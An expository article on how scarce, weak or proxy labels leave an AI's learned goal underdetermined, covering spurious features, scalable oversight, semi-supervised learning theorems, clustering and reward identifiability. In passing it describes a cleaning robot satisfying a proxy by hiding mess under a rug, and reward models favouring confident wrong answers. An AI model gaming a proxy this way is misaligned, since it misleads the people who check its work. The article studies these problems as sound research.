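# Specifying desired behaviour when training labels are incomplete or absent

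## What labels specify and what their absence leaves open

In machine learning, a program called a model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The people who build a model usually show which behaviour they want with labels. A label is a signal attached to one training example that records the output they wanted or how good an output was, such as the word "spam" beside an email or a thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply. The examples themselves, the size of the model and the training procedure also influence what the model learns, but only labels are there to convey what somebody wants.

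Labels are often scarce, and *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, gives two practical reasons. It is impractical for people to evaluate a system's behaviour constantly, and some outputs, such as a summary of a whole book or a complex piece of code, are hard to evaluate however much effort people put in. When labels are scarce, several goals can fit the available labels equally well, and something other than the labels then determines which goal the model learns.

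A true label is the answer that the people setting the task would accept as correct, whether or not anyone has recorded it. The intended concept is the distinction or goal they want the model to learn.

### Learning with and without labels

In supervised learning, every training example has a label, and training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in examples without labels, for instance by grouping similar photographs. Semi-supervised learning combines a small labelled set with a large unlabelled one. Self-supervised learning makes targets out of the data by hiding part of each example and training the model to predict it.

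Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, begin with a self-supervised stage called pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The training targets are plentiful, but they record what people wrote rather than what anyone wants the model to do. In post-training, developers use demonstrations, ratings and rewards to turn the text predictor into a usable product.

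Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a system that acts, by giving it numerical rewards and adjusting it to collect more of them. The reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each state, action or outcome. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Nobody can write down such a rule for "give a helpful reply", so developers collect human or machine judgements and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model can score far more outputs than people could read, but any systematic error in it becomes part of what the agent learns to aim for.

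### Three ways for labels to fall short

People tend to say "not enough labels" about three rather different situations.

Sometimes the labels are correct but few. A hospital might have ten thousand scans, only two hundred of which a specialist has read. Each reading is reliable, and with more money the hospital could pay for more readings.

Training signals are sometimes plentiful but weak, indirect or present on only some of the examples. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a user who supplies statistics about a whole collection of text, such as that sentences contain at least one noun on average, instead of labelling individual sentences. Partial feedback carries some but not all of the information about the wanted behaviour, and often takes the form of comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano,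 Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour they preferred. The agents had no access to the reward function, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment.

A proxy label, which is a recorded quantity that stands in for a wanted but unrecorded one, is also a weak signal. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office-cleaning robot whose users care about how happy they would be with the result after inspecting it for a few hours. Such inspections take too long to repeat for every training run, so the designers instead use whether the user seems pleased or whether any dirt is visible. In its post about their paper, OpenAI called the gap between such approximations and what people care about "an important source of accident risk".

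Sometimes there are no labels for the intended concept at all. The goal the model learns then comes from its architecture, its pretraining data and the procedure its designers chose. Failures can also go unnoticed, because nobody has a correct answer to check against.

Another correct label always helps, though how much depends on which input it covers. But many more weak signals may repeat the errors in the existing ones.

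### The support replies

Suppose a company wants to train a model to tell good customer support replies from bad ones. It has 1,000 replies that its staff sent to customers, and reviewers have marked 20 of them as good or bad. Among those 20, the accurate replies are all confident, and the inaccurate ones are full of "I think" and "possibly". "Reward accuracy" and "reward confidence" therefore both match all 20 labels, but the two rules give different results on 294 (30%) of the other 980 replies.

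| Kind of reply | "Reward accuracy" | "Reward confidence" | Present among the 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and confident | good | good | yes |
| Accurate but hedged | good | bad | no |
| Wrong but confident | bad | good | no |
| Wrong and hedged | bad | bad | yes |

The goal is underdetermined because two or more goals fit all the training signal equally well. If the company cares about accuracy, confidence is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with accuracy in the training data but is not the same thing.

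Holding back some of the 20 replies as a test, the standard precaution in machine learning, does not help, because both rules pass that test too. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, put this formally. Take a class of rules $\mathcal{F}$ and a source of labelled data $p$, and write $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ for the expected error of rule $f$ on data from that source. The near-optimal set is

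$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \}.$$

For small ε, the rules in this set give nearly identical predictions on anything drawn from $p$, so they cannot be distinguished using fresh data from $p$. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measures underspecification in a similar way, by counting the ways of fitting the data that lead to different predictions outside the training distribution.

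Running both rules over the 980 unlabelled replies identifies the 294 on which they disagree, but it doesn't show which rule the company meant. A second company that wants its staff to sound sure of themselves and cares little about the facts could have the same 1,000 replies with the same 20 marks, and for that company "reward confidence" would be the right rule. A procedure that uses only the replies and the marks has to treat the two companies alike, so it gets the wrong result for at least one of them.

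One correct label on a disputed reply decides between these two rules. If a reviewer marks a hedged but accurate reply as good, that rules out "reward confidence". Only 30% of the 980 replies are disputed, so a reviewer picking at random needs a little over three tries on average to find one.

Lee and colleagues built a training method on this principle. Their running example is a classifier trained on cows on grass and camels on sand, which could be sorting by animal or by background. The method trains one network with several output heads, each of which must fit the labels. An added penalty pushes the heads' predictions on unlabelled images towards statistical independence. The penalty doesn't simply reward disagreement, because a head that always gives the opposite of another head's answer still relies on the same features. The method then ranks the unlabelled images by how far the heads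 differ, asks a person to label the top few (a cow in the desert, for example), and keeps the head that scores best. When the spurious feature matched the labels perfectly in training, 4 labels chosen this way beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128, and in some experiments a single label was enough. The result depends on at least one head having learned the intended concept, since otherwise the extra labels only select the least bad of several wrong rules.

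The support example is simpler than real cases in two respects. First, it has only two candidate rules, and the deciding label might not rule out a third, such as "reward accuracy, except in replies about refunds". Second, it assumes the label is correct. If a reviewer makes random errors one time in ten, a single label picks the right rule 90% of the time, and the majority of three labels does so about 97% of the time. But a hurried reviewer who cannot check the facts is likely to mark confident, wrong replies as good. These errors fall on the replies that the two rules would score differently, and if they are common enough, collecting more labels makes the wrong rule look more certain.

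There is some evidence that this confusion affects real systems. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested language reward models against a reasonable ordering in which a plain correct answer ranks highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. All the reward models significantly preferred plain wrong answers, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged. The finding does not show where the bias came from. The human judgements might themselves have favoured confidence, or they might have failed to separate it from accuracy.

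### How the problem entered AI safety

Researchers concerned with the safety of advanced AI wrote about this ambiguity before they wrote about the cost of labels. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) considers a system that learns what to value from outcomes rated by people. If people rate happy humans highly and suffering humans low, the simplest generalisation may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, which cheap animatronics would satisfy. Probably no one would think to include a low-rated animatronic in the training data. Soares concluded that a safe system must identify dimensions that its training data leave unspecified and ask its operators about them. He also noted that such a system could spend a week asking about wind patterns before asking whether brains matter. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, which Soares and Benja Fallenstein first drafted in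 2014, lists the task as an open technical problem called "ambiguity identification".

Soares illustrates the danger with an old story about a classifier that seemed to detect tanks hidden in woods but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) tell it with Soviet and American tanks. The story is best taken as a parable, since its details change between tellings. They also give a more believable example from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory once had a classifier that identified bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. The classifier was relying on the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day the slides were prepared.

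The section on "scalable oversight" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* supposes that designers can evaluate the true objective only rarely because doing so takes too many resources. Amodei and colleagues propose semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a framework for this setting, and a footnote credits much of the discussion to an informal essay by one of them, Paul Christiano. The agent sees its reward on a small fraction of episodes or time steps but is judged on all of them. In the random version, chance decides which episodes show a reward. In the active version, the agent makes a limited number of requests for the reward, choosing where it would be most informative. The least ambitious approach ignores the unlabelled episodes and learns slowly from the rest. The research question is how closely an agent can match one that sees every reward.

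When an agent sees its true reward only occasionally, much of the hoped-for gain comes from learning proxies for that reward. A cleaning robot might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the detailed human evaluation fairly well, and later that looking for visible dirt is even easier. The robot still needs occasional true evaluations, because the user may be satisfied when the mess is only hidden under the rug. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests starting with simple control tasks in which the reward is given on a random 10% of episodes. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2016) formalised the setting differently, with the reward available in some environments and missing in others.

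Taylor and colleagues regarded scarce rewards and ambiguous training data as the same underlying technical challenge, but the support replies suggest keeping them apart. If the reviewers had drawn their 20 replies at random from a pool where three in ten are disputed, the chance of missing every disputed one would be 0.7 to the power of 20, less than one in a thousand. So the 20 almost certainly came from an unrepresentative source, perhaps cases that supervisors remembered as clear triumphs or clear disasters. Ten thousand more replies from the same source would still fit both rules. A goal is identifiable when unlimited data of the given kind would single it out, up to differences that do not matter. Between these two rules, accuracy is identifiable from correct labels on random replies, but not from any number of labels on the cases supervisors remembered.

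"Scalable oversight" has since shifted in meaning. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes it as the supervision of models whose capabilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's, so that the supervisor can offer only "weak supervision". According to an article from the Future of Life Institute, Christiano already had this worry and wanted ways to measure how well machines do what people want even as the machines surpass human intelligence. In that situation the supervisor's labels may be wrong, and collecting more of them would not fix this.

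### What theorems, experiments, inspection and deployment can establish

A theorem can show that no method will recover a goal from a given kind of data, as the argument about the two companies does for a simple case, or that some method will if certain assumptions hold. It cannot show whether those assumptions hold for a real set of support replies. Nor can it show which rule a particular neural network would adopt, because networks favour some rules over others. Lee and colleagues note that ordinary training tends to settle on the most salient features, the ones a model picks out most readily.

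Controlled experiments can measure those leanings. The most useful design for this subject is the hidden-label test, in which researchers withhold the true labels from training and use them only to score the result. For the support replies, researchers would check the facts in all 1,000, reveal 20 marks to the training procedure, and then look above all at the 294 disputes. A model that learned "reward confidence" would still score 70% on the other 980 replies, so it could be mistaken for a model that had learned to judge accuracy, but not very well. Any leak of the labels weakens the test. Lee and colleagues point out that earlier methods used labelled data from the target setting for tuning, which would be impossible where no labels exist.

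Hidden-label tests also need tasks with known answers, while the worrying cases are those where nobody knows the answer. A design called "sandwiching", which *What Is AI Safety?* credits to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, partly addresses this problem. Researchers choose a model that is more capable at some task than its supervisors but less capable than a group of experts. The supervisors try to get good work out of the model, and researchers use the experts' judgements only to grade the results. Researchers can still only extrapolate from success on these tasks to tasks that are beyond every expert.

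Inspection means looking inside a trained model. The most common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) to test whether a piece of information can be read from them. A successful probe shows that the information is present in readable form, but not that the model uses it, and the probe may be detecting something else. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compared ordinary linear probes with probes deliberately trained to detect merely correlated features, and found that ordinary probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on spurious correlations. Probes therefore have the labelling problem too. A probe trained on the 20 marked replies could score perfectly by detecting either accuracy or confidence, and the score would be the same in either case.

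Deployed systems let researchers study real users at large scale, with the labels that organisations actually had, which laboratory experiments cannot do. This evidence can show that a failure happens in practice and whom it affects. It seldom shows how common the failure is, because the true label usually went unrecorded, and a customer who received a confident, wrong answer may have rated it five stars before discovering the error. Causes are also hard to identify, because a company's training data, model and customers often change in the same year. If the company pays someone to check the facts in a random sample of old replies and keeps the results out of training, it has a small hidden-label test on data from real use.

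## Theorems on what unlabelled data can settle

The support company has 980 replies that nobody has marked, and it could probably pull a million more from its archive at little cost. The company might hope that enough of them would make up for the missing marks.

Suppose each input $x$, such as a reply, has a label $y$. Unlabelled examples show the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, including how many replies are long, full of hedges or about refunds. The task is to predict the label of a given input, which depends on $p(y \mid x)$. Any labelling rule is compatible with any distribution of inputs, so two companies could have the same archive of replies and want different labels for it. Unlabelled examples can therefore favour one labelling rule over another only if we assume a link between $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$.

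### Assumptions that link inputs to labels

Semi-supervised methods, whose algorithms and scores come in a later section, mostly rely on some version of these assumptions:

- **Cluster assumption:** inputs in the same cluster have the same label.
- **Low-density separation:** the boundary between two labels runs through a region where inputs are rare.
- **Smoothness:** two inputs that lie close together in a crowded region have similar labels.
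- **Manifold assumption:** inputs with many measurements, such as photographs, lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, and labels change slowly along that surface.

A false assumption can make a method learn the wrong rule. Suppose that most support replies contain either almost no hedging words or many, with few in between. A method that relies on low-density separation will put its boundary in that gap and so reward confidence, even if the company cares about accuracy. A million more unlabelled replies would only make the gap clearer. The same assumption would be true for a company that wants confident replies.

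Unlabelled data can mislead a learner even when each label has its own cluster. Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, give an example with two bell-shaped groups of points on a line, one for each label. One group is centred on 0 and the other, twice as wide, on 4. The wide group spreads into the narrow one, so cutting at the sparsest point between them produces about a quarter more errors than the best cut. If the groups have equal width and are centred on 0 and 2, they merge into a single hump and the best cut is at its densest point. In these cases, ignoring the unlabelled points and fitting a threshold to a modest number of labels would work better than looking for a sparse place to cut. Ben-David and colleagues also object that there is no reliable way to check whether the common assumptions hold for a given problem.

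### How many labels the distribution of inputs can save

Without any such assumption, unlabelled data might still reduce the number of labels a method needs. To find the limit, Ben-David and colleagues considered the most generous case, in which the method is given $p(x)$ exactly, as if the archive were infinite. They compared how many labels this method and a supervised one each need in the worst case.

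Their simplest problem is a threshold. Each input is a number, and its label is "yes" up to some unknown cut-off and "no" above it. Once a few labels are in, the cut-off must lie between the highest "yes" and the lowest "no". A supervised method can simply place its cut-off at the highest "yes". To keep its error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, it needs at most

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

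labels. A method that has $p(x)$ can instead choose the point that splits the remaining probability in half, and its requirement falls to about half that number plus a smaller term. For an error of 1% with 95% confidence, the two guarantees come to 300 labels and 185. Ben-David and colleagues also proved a nearly matching lower bound, so no cleverer use of $p(x)$ would beat the simple supervised method by much more than a factor of two.

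The proof works by stretching the crowded parts of the line and squeezing the empty ones until the inputs are spread evenly. A threshold is still a threshold afterwards, so the problem is exactly as hard as before. Any smooth distribution can be flattened this way, including one with two obvious clusters, so the clusters don't make the problem easier. The argument works because the cut-off could be anywhere, including the middle of a cluster. With noisy labels, too, methods that use unlabelled data need the same order of labels as methods that don't, both for thresholds and for unions of intervals. Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that for any class of rules, unlabelled data reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, though the constant may depend on the class.

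Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, confirmed much of this conjecture. For a finite class of rules that includes "always yes" and "always no", they showed that unlabelled data reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of at most the order of the logarithm of the number of rules, if the supervised method is allowed twice the error. They also showed that no single constant bounds this factor for every class, and that for some infinite classes it has no limit.

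Their example also works for the support replies. Suppose each reply has a long list of yes/no properties that occur independently, and "good" means having one particular property, but nobody knows which. The most common property appears in half the replies, the 13th most common in a quarter and the 1,021st in a tenth. Unlabelled replies show which properties are common. A company that can tolerate 10% error may treat any property rarer than one in ten as if it never occurred, which leaves about a thousand candidates however long the list is. Without the unlabelled replies, every property that matches the labels remains a candidate. On a long enough list, many properties match by chance, and for any fixed number of labels the supervised method does barely better than a coin flip.

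For this kind of rule, *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* (2019) puts the saving at a factor of order $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of properties on the list. There is no saving if every conceivable rule is a candidate. The supply of unlabelled examples also matters. In the construction of Darnstädt and colleagues, the number of unlabelled examples grows with the length of the list. *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* (2019) proves that a finite supply cannot provide an error guarantee for a problem that has none, although exact knowledge of $p(x)$ can.

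In the property example, unlabelled data reduce the number of labels needed because they show which rules rarely disagree in practice. They do not help decide between rules that often disagree, such as "reward accuracy" and "reward confidence".

Unlabelled data can help substantially under some assumptions. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, treat the inputs as a mixture of components, with labels that vary smoothly within each component and a margin that measures how far apart the components are. They found large classes of problems in which semi-supervised methods significantly outperform supervised ones when labels are limited. Researchers are still studying how many labels unlabelled data can save without such assumptions. The questions in *Relatively Smart II* (2026) include whether it can substantially reduce the number of labels a demanding kind of learner needs, and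 whether any method could do so in a practical amount of computing time.

### When the label causes the input

Whether to expect a link between $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ may depend on the direction of causation between input and label. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, use the example of handwritten digits, where the label causes the input because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. In other problems the input causes the label, as when a biologist predicts from a DNA sequence how a cell will splice it.

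Their key assumption is that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect carries no information about how often each cause occurs. If the input is the cause, then $p(y \mid x)$ is the mechanism and $p(x)$ is the distribution of causes. Knowing one tells us nothing about the other, and Schölkopf and colleagues call semi-supervised learning "pointless" in this case. If the label is the cause, the inputs are a mixture with one part for each label:

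$$p(x) = \sum_y p(x \mid y)\, p(y).$$

Handwritten sevens and ones form separate clusters because the writer intended different digits, so the clusters carry information about the labels. This also gives a reason for the cluster assumption to hold. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) adds that co-training, an older semi-supervised method supported by a theorem, requires groups of features that are independent of each other given the label, as expected if the label caused them all.

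Schölkopf and colleagues say that their paper proves no theorems, but they checked the prediction against published results. Among 31 regression data sets, they judged seven to have a target that caused some of the inputs, and semi-supervised regression reduced the error on all seven (p = 0.0156). On the nine where they judged that the inputs caused the target, it usually helped little (p = 0.6523). Results on classification data sets showed the same pattern. This evidence is suggestive but limited, because the researchers sorted the data sets by their own judgement, 0.0156 is the smallest p-value possible from their test with seven data sets, and the two collections of classification data contained only one and three causal examples. According to *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), later work found similar results for natural language.

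Unlabelled replies reduce the number of labels needed in the property example, so calling them "pointless" is also too strong. In that example, the properties of a reply determine its label, and the frequencies of the properties don't indicate which one the company wants. The causal argument rules out learning the labelling rule itself from $p(x)$, but a method can still learn which mistakes would be too rare to matter.

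When a reviewer marks a reply, gives it a thumbs-down or chooses between two clips, the output causes the label. If the argument above is right, unlabelled outputs therefore carry little information about the labels people most often use to say what they want. A shared cause could change this. If experienced staff write replies that are both accurate and distinctive in style, clusters of similar replies do carry some information about accuracy, so Schölkopf and colleagues group such cases with those where the label causes the output.

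### Clustering and Kleinberg's theorem

With no labels at all, the usual hope is that the data fall into natural groups. A clustering method takes the distances between points and returns a partition, meaning a division of the points into groups. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proposed three axioms for such a method:

- **Scale-invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the groups unchanged.
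- **Richness:** every possible partition is the output for some set of distances.
- **Consistency:** if points within a group move closer together, or stay put, and points in different groups move further apart, or stay put, the groups do not change.

Kleinberg proved that no method satisfies all three. His proof constructs one set of distances for which the method would have to return two different answers. Suppose the support replies could fall into two groups, billing and technical, or into four, with billing split into refunds and invoices and technical into logins and crashes. By richness, the method must return each partition for some distances. By consistency, it must then return that partition whenever distances within groups are small enough and distances between groups are large enough. For example, it might have to return the two groups when distances within them are at most 1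 and distances between them are at least 2, and the four groups when the limits are 1 and 3.

Now suppose replies on the same narrow topic are 0.1 apart, replies on different topics in the same department are 1 apart, and replies from different departments are 10 apart. The method must return two groups. If we triple every distance, to 0.3, 3 and 30, it must return four. This contradicts scale-invariance, which requires the same answer both times. The argument doesn't depend on these particular numbers, because we can always make the smallest distance small enough for it to work.

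Any two of the axioms are compatible. Kleinberg showed this with single linkage, which repeatedly joins the closest groups until a stopping rule applies. Stopping at a fixed number of groups violates only richness, stopping at a fixed distance violates only scale-invariance, and stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates only consistency. The person running the method has to choose the stopping rule, and so decide how fine the groups should be.

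Consistency is the most disputed axiom. If the refund replies move much closer together and so do the invoice replies, while the distance between the two topics stays the same, a sensible method might well split billing into two groups. *Clustering Redemption* applies the requirement only when the number of clusters, which a cost function determines, stays the same. Single linkage then satisfies the modified axioms, and so does k-means if the data divide well into clusters.

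Ackerman and Ben-David (2008), in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, argue that the impossibility is largely an artefact of Kleinberg's formalism. They apply the axioms to a quality measure, a function that scores the strength of a proposed partition of the data. Versions of the axioms are then mutually consistent, and several natural measures satisfy them. A quality measure avoids the contradiction because it can give high scores to both a two-group and a four-group partition of the same data. Hierarchical methods, which return a tree of nested groups, have a similar advantage, and *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (2026) proves that they can satisfy counterparts of all three axioms.

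These replies undercut the idea that clustering is incoherent. But a company that wants a single partition still has to say whether it wants two groups or four, because both partitions can score highly and the same tree can contain both.

### Hidden factors that fit the data equally well

Representation learning is more ambitious than clustering because the goal is to recover the hidden factors that produced the data, such as the size and brightness of an object in an image. A representation is "disentangled" if a change in one factor changes only one part of it. If a model could separate the factors this way without labels, a person might need only a few labels to identify the factor that matters.

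Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible in general. The idea is easiest to see with two factors, size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$, each following a standard bell curve (a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1) independently of the other. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi} \exp\left(-\frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2}{2}\right).$$

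It depends only on the distance from the centre, so the cloud of points is perfectly round. Rotate it by 45 degrees to get two new factors:

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Suppose an image is $x = g(z_1, z_2)$, where $z_1$ sets size, $z_2$ sets brightness, and the two are independent standard Gaussians. Rotating them by 45 degrees, for example, gives new factors $z_1'$ and $z_2'$ that are also independent standard Gaussians. Rotating the new factors back and applying $g$ produces images with exactly the same distribution, yet changing $z_1'$ alone changes both size and brightness. A method that uses only images therefore cannot identify the real pair of factors, however many images it has, and a representation that separates one pair mixes up the other.

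By the theorem, any set of two or more independent factors with a density, Gaussian or not, has infinitely many alternatives that mix all the factors together. One can construct such alternatives by stretching each factor's scale until the factor becomes Gaussian, rotating, and then undoing the stretching. Restrictions on $g$ can make the factors recoverable. For example, if the observations are a linear mixture of independent non-Gaussian factors, an older result guarantees that a method can recover them. The next section covers a similar ambiguity in reward functions.

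Locatello and colleagues point out that, despite their theorem, the task may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a suitable inductive bias (a built-in preference for some solutions over others) can exploit. So they tested the biases of existing methods. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets with known true factors, using six methods, six values of each method's main setting and 50 random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, such as a network's starting weights. They then scored the models on six measures of disentanglement.

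No method was consistently the best. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores on average, and method and hyperparameter setting together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, and a good run with a bad setting often beat a bad run with a good one.

The variation would matter less if one could pick out the good runs, but measures of disentanglement need true labels or the full process that generated the data. Locatello and colleagues tried scores that need no labels, such as how well a model reconstructs its input, and found no clear relationship with disentanglement. They also chose settings on a data set with known factors and reused them on another. The chosen settings matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time on the same data set and measure, but only 59.3% on a different data set, and 54.9% when the measure changed too. Even with good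 settings, one still has to tell good random seeds from bad ones. Models with higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably need fewer labelled examples on a later task.

The study used simple data sets and a range of settings fixed in advance, and a different range might have favoured some methods. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that measures of disentanglement do not always agree. Still, the study tests fairly directly whether ordinary design choices supply the missing information, and on these data sets they did not do so reliably.

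### Adding a little side information

Surprisingly little extra information can break the tie between the two pairs of factors. Suppose somebody records whether each image came from a morning or an afternoon session, and that brightness varies more in the afternoon, with a variance of 4 instead of 1. Size varies equally in both. In the morning the cloud is round and the rotation is undetectable. In the afternoon the cloud is an ellipse, and the rotated factors have covariance

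$$\frac{\operatorname{var}(z_1) - \operatorname{var}(z_2)}{2} = \frac{1 - 4}{2} = -1.5,$$

so they are no longer independent. If we require the factors to be independent in both sessions, only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees survive, and these merely swap size and brightness or flip their signs. Within this family of rotations the factors are now identifiable, though nobody has labelled a single image with its size or brightness. The trick fails if both variances grow by the same amount, since the afternoon cloud is then round as well.

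This calculation deals only with rotations. Results by Aapo Hyvärinen and colleagues cover more general functions, using the order of observations in time or some other recorded variable in place of the sessions. Locatello and colleagues recommend temporal structure as a promising setting for this reason. They also suggest grouping information, such as knowing that two images show the same object. If two images match in size and differ only in brightness, both rotated factors change between them, so preferring explanations in which one factor changes at a time favours the original factors.

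Side information of this kind identifies the factors, but choosing the ones people care about still requires a label or an instruction.

### Worst cases and ordinary data

Most of these theorems concern worst cases. Ben-David and colleagues count the labels needed for the hardest rule in the class, and the unlimited savings in the property example depend on an adversary who chooses the frequencies. Darnstädt and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a supervised method stays within a constant factor of one that has $p(x)$ for the "vast majority" of combinations of rule and distribution, and they show that exceptions exist. Ordinary data may be easier to learn from. For example, photographs of cats and dogs could easily form clusters that match the labels people want, and a semi-supervised method would then do far better than any worst-case guarantee.

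It is impossible to tell from an archive alone whether it is of this kind. The support company could test this by having someone fact-check a few random replies from each of its two clusters. If replies in the same cluster get both good and bad marks, that cluster does not have a single label.

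## Theorems on what partial feedback reveals about a goal

For many goals, people can't provide true labels but can give partial feedback, such as demonstrating a task, scoring an attempt or saying which of two attempts they prefer. Reward learning tries to infer the reward function behind this feedback. The theory assumes that a person has a reward function $R^*$ that the learning system never sees, and that the person's feedback depends on $R^*$ in some known way. The system looks for a reward function that would have produced the same feedback, and an agent then learns to maximise it. Most of the theorems assume unlimited feedback, so they concern the kind of feedback rather than its amount. A later section covers experiments on learning rewards from a few annotations.

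The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and moves to a new state. The environment's dynamics are the probabilities of moving to each new state, which depend only on the old state and the action. The return is the total reward along the way, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

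### A reward of zero explains any demonstration

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the case where the feedback is a demonstration of optimal behaviour. A reward function that is zero everywhere always fits the demonstration, because it gives every policy a return of zero and so makes every policy optimal.

Many nontrivial reward functions can be consistent with the same demonstrated policy. A policy is optimal if, in every state, its action leads to at least as much expected return as any alternative. When the policy and the dynamics are known, each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the rewards. If two reward functions satisfy all the inequalities, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either.

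Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the demonstrated policy beats the alternatives most clearly. A standard optimisation method can find this function efficiently. This rule excludes the zero reward whenever another candidate distinguishes between the policies. But the designers added this preference, and the demonstrator may have thought the alternatives nearly as good.

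### Changes to the reward that feedback cannot detect

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions several kinds of feedback cannot tell apart. They treat a feedback source as a function $f$ that turns a reward function into the feedback a person with that reward function would give. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no amount of this feedback can distinguish $R_1$ from $R_2$. They treat the later use of the reward function, such as computing an optimal policy, as another function $g$. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if $g(R_1) = g(R_2)$ whenever $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$.

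The best-known harmless change is potential shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives a number to each state, with zero for states where the task ends, and set

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$. The agent receives a credit for entering a state and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole episode, the first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$ and the second, after discounting, adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The terms in $\Phi(s_1)$ cancel, as do all the later ones, and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent cannot change where it started, so shaping leaves the ranking of policies as it was.

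Skalse and colleagues proved the following results for a fixed environment and unlimited feedback.

| Feedback | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations of every optimal action | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Demonstrations with errors that are rarer when they cost more | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while the average stays the same |
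| Exact scores for complete episodes | Potential shaping with $\Phi = 0$ at the start, and any change on steps the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of complete episodes | Potential shaping with the same $\Phi$ at every start, and any change on steps the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour, whatever their lengths | Only changes on steps that cannot happen |

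"Noisy" has a precise meaning here. Someone who compares two stretches with returns $G_1$ and $G_2$ prefers the first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (G_1 - G_2)}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Oddly, noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones. Mistakes are more common when the two returns are close, so the rate of mistakes shows how far apart they are. Perfect comparisons show only which is higher.

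*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) gives an example where it matters whether comparisons are noisy. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one has equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. If the prize is 11, the risky action is better on average, and if it is 9, the safe one is. In both cases the person prefers winning to safety and safety to losing, so perfect comparisons of outcomes never reveal which action is better. Noisy comparisons can in principle, because the rate of mistakes depends on the size of the prize. With $\beta = 1$, the person would mistakenly choose safety over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11 and once in 8,100 if it is 9. Nobody is likely to collect enough comparisons to measure this difference, and the calculation assumes that real mistakes follow the formula exactly.

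Most of the ambiguity in the table is harmless when computing an optimal policy for the same environment, but it can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose a delivery robot's lift stops at the right floor half the time and at the wrong floor otherwise. Rewards of 10 for the right floor and 0 for the wrong one average 5, as do rewards of 0 and 10, or 1,005 and −995, so demonstrations in this building are equally consistent with all three pairs. If a repair makes the lift stop at the right floor nine times in ten, the three averages become 9, 1 and 805.

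Skalse and colleagues proved that this can happen wherever the dynamics differ. If the dynamics change for a state and action, an undetectable change to the reward can give that action any average reward. This change to the reward moves it between the action's possible outcomes, so the result does not hold if the reward depends only on the state and action.

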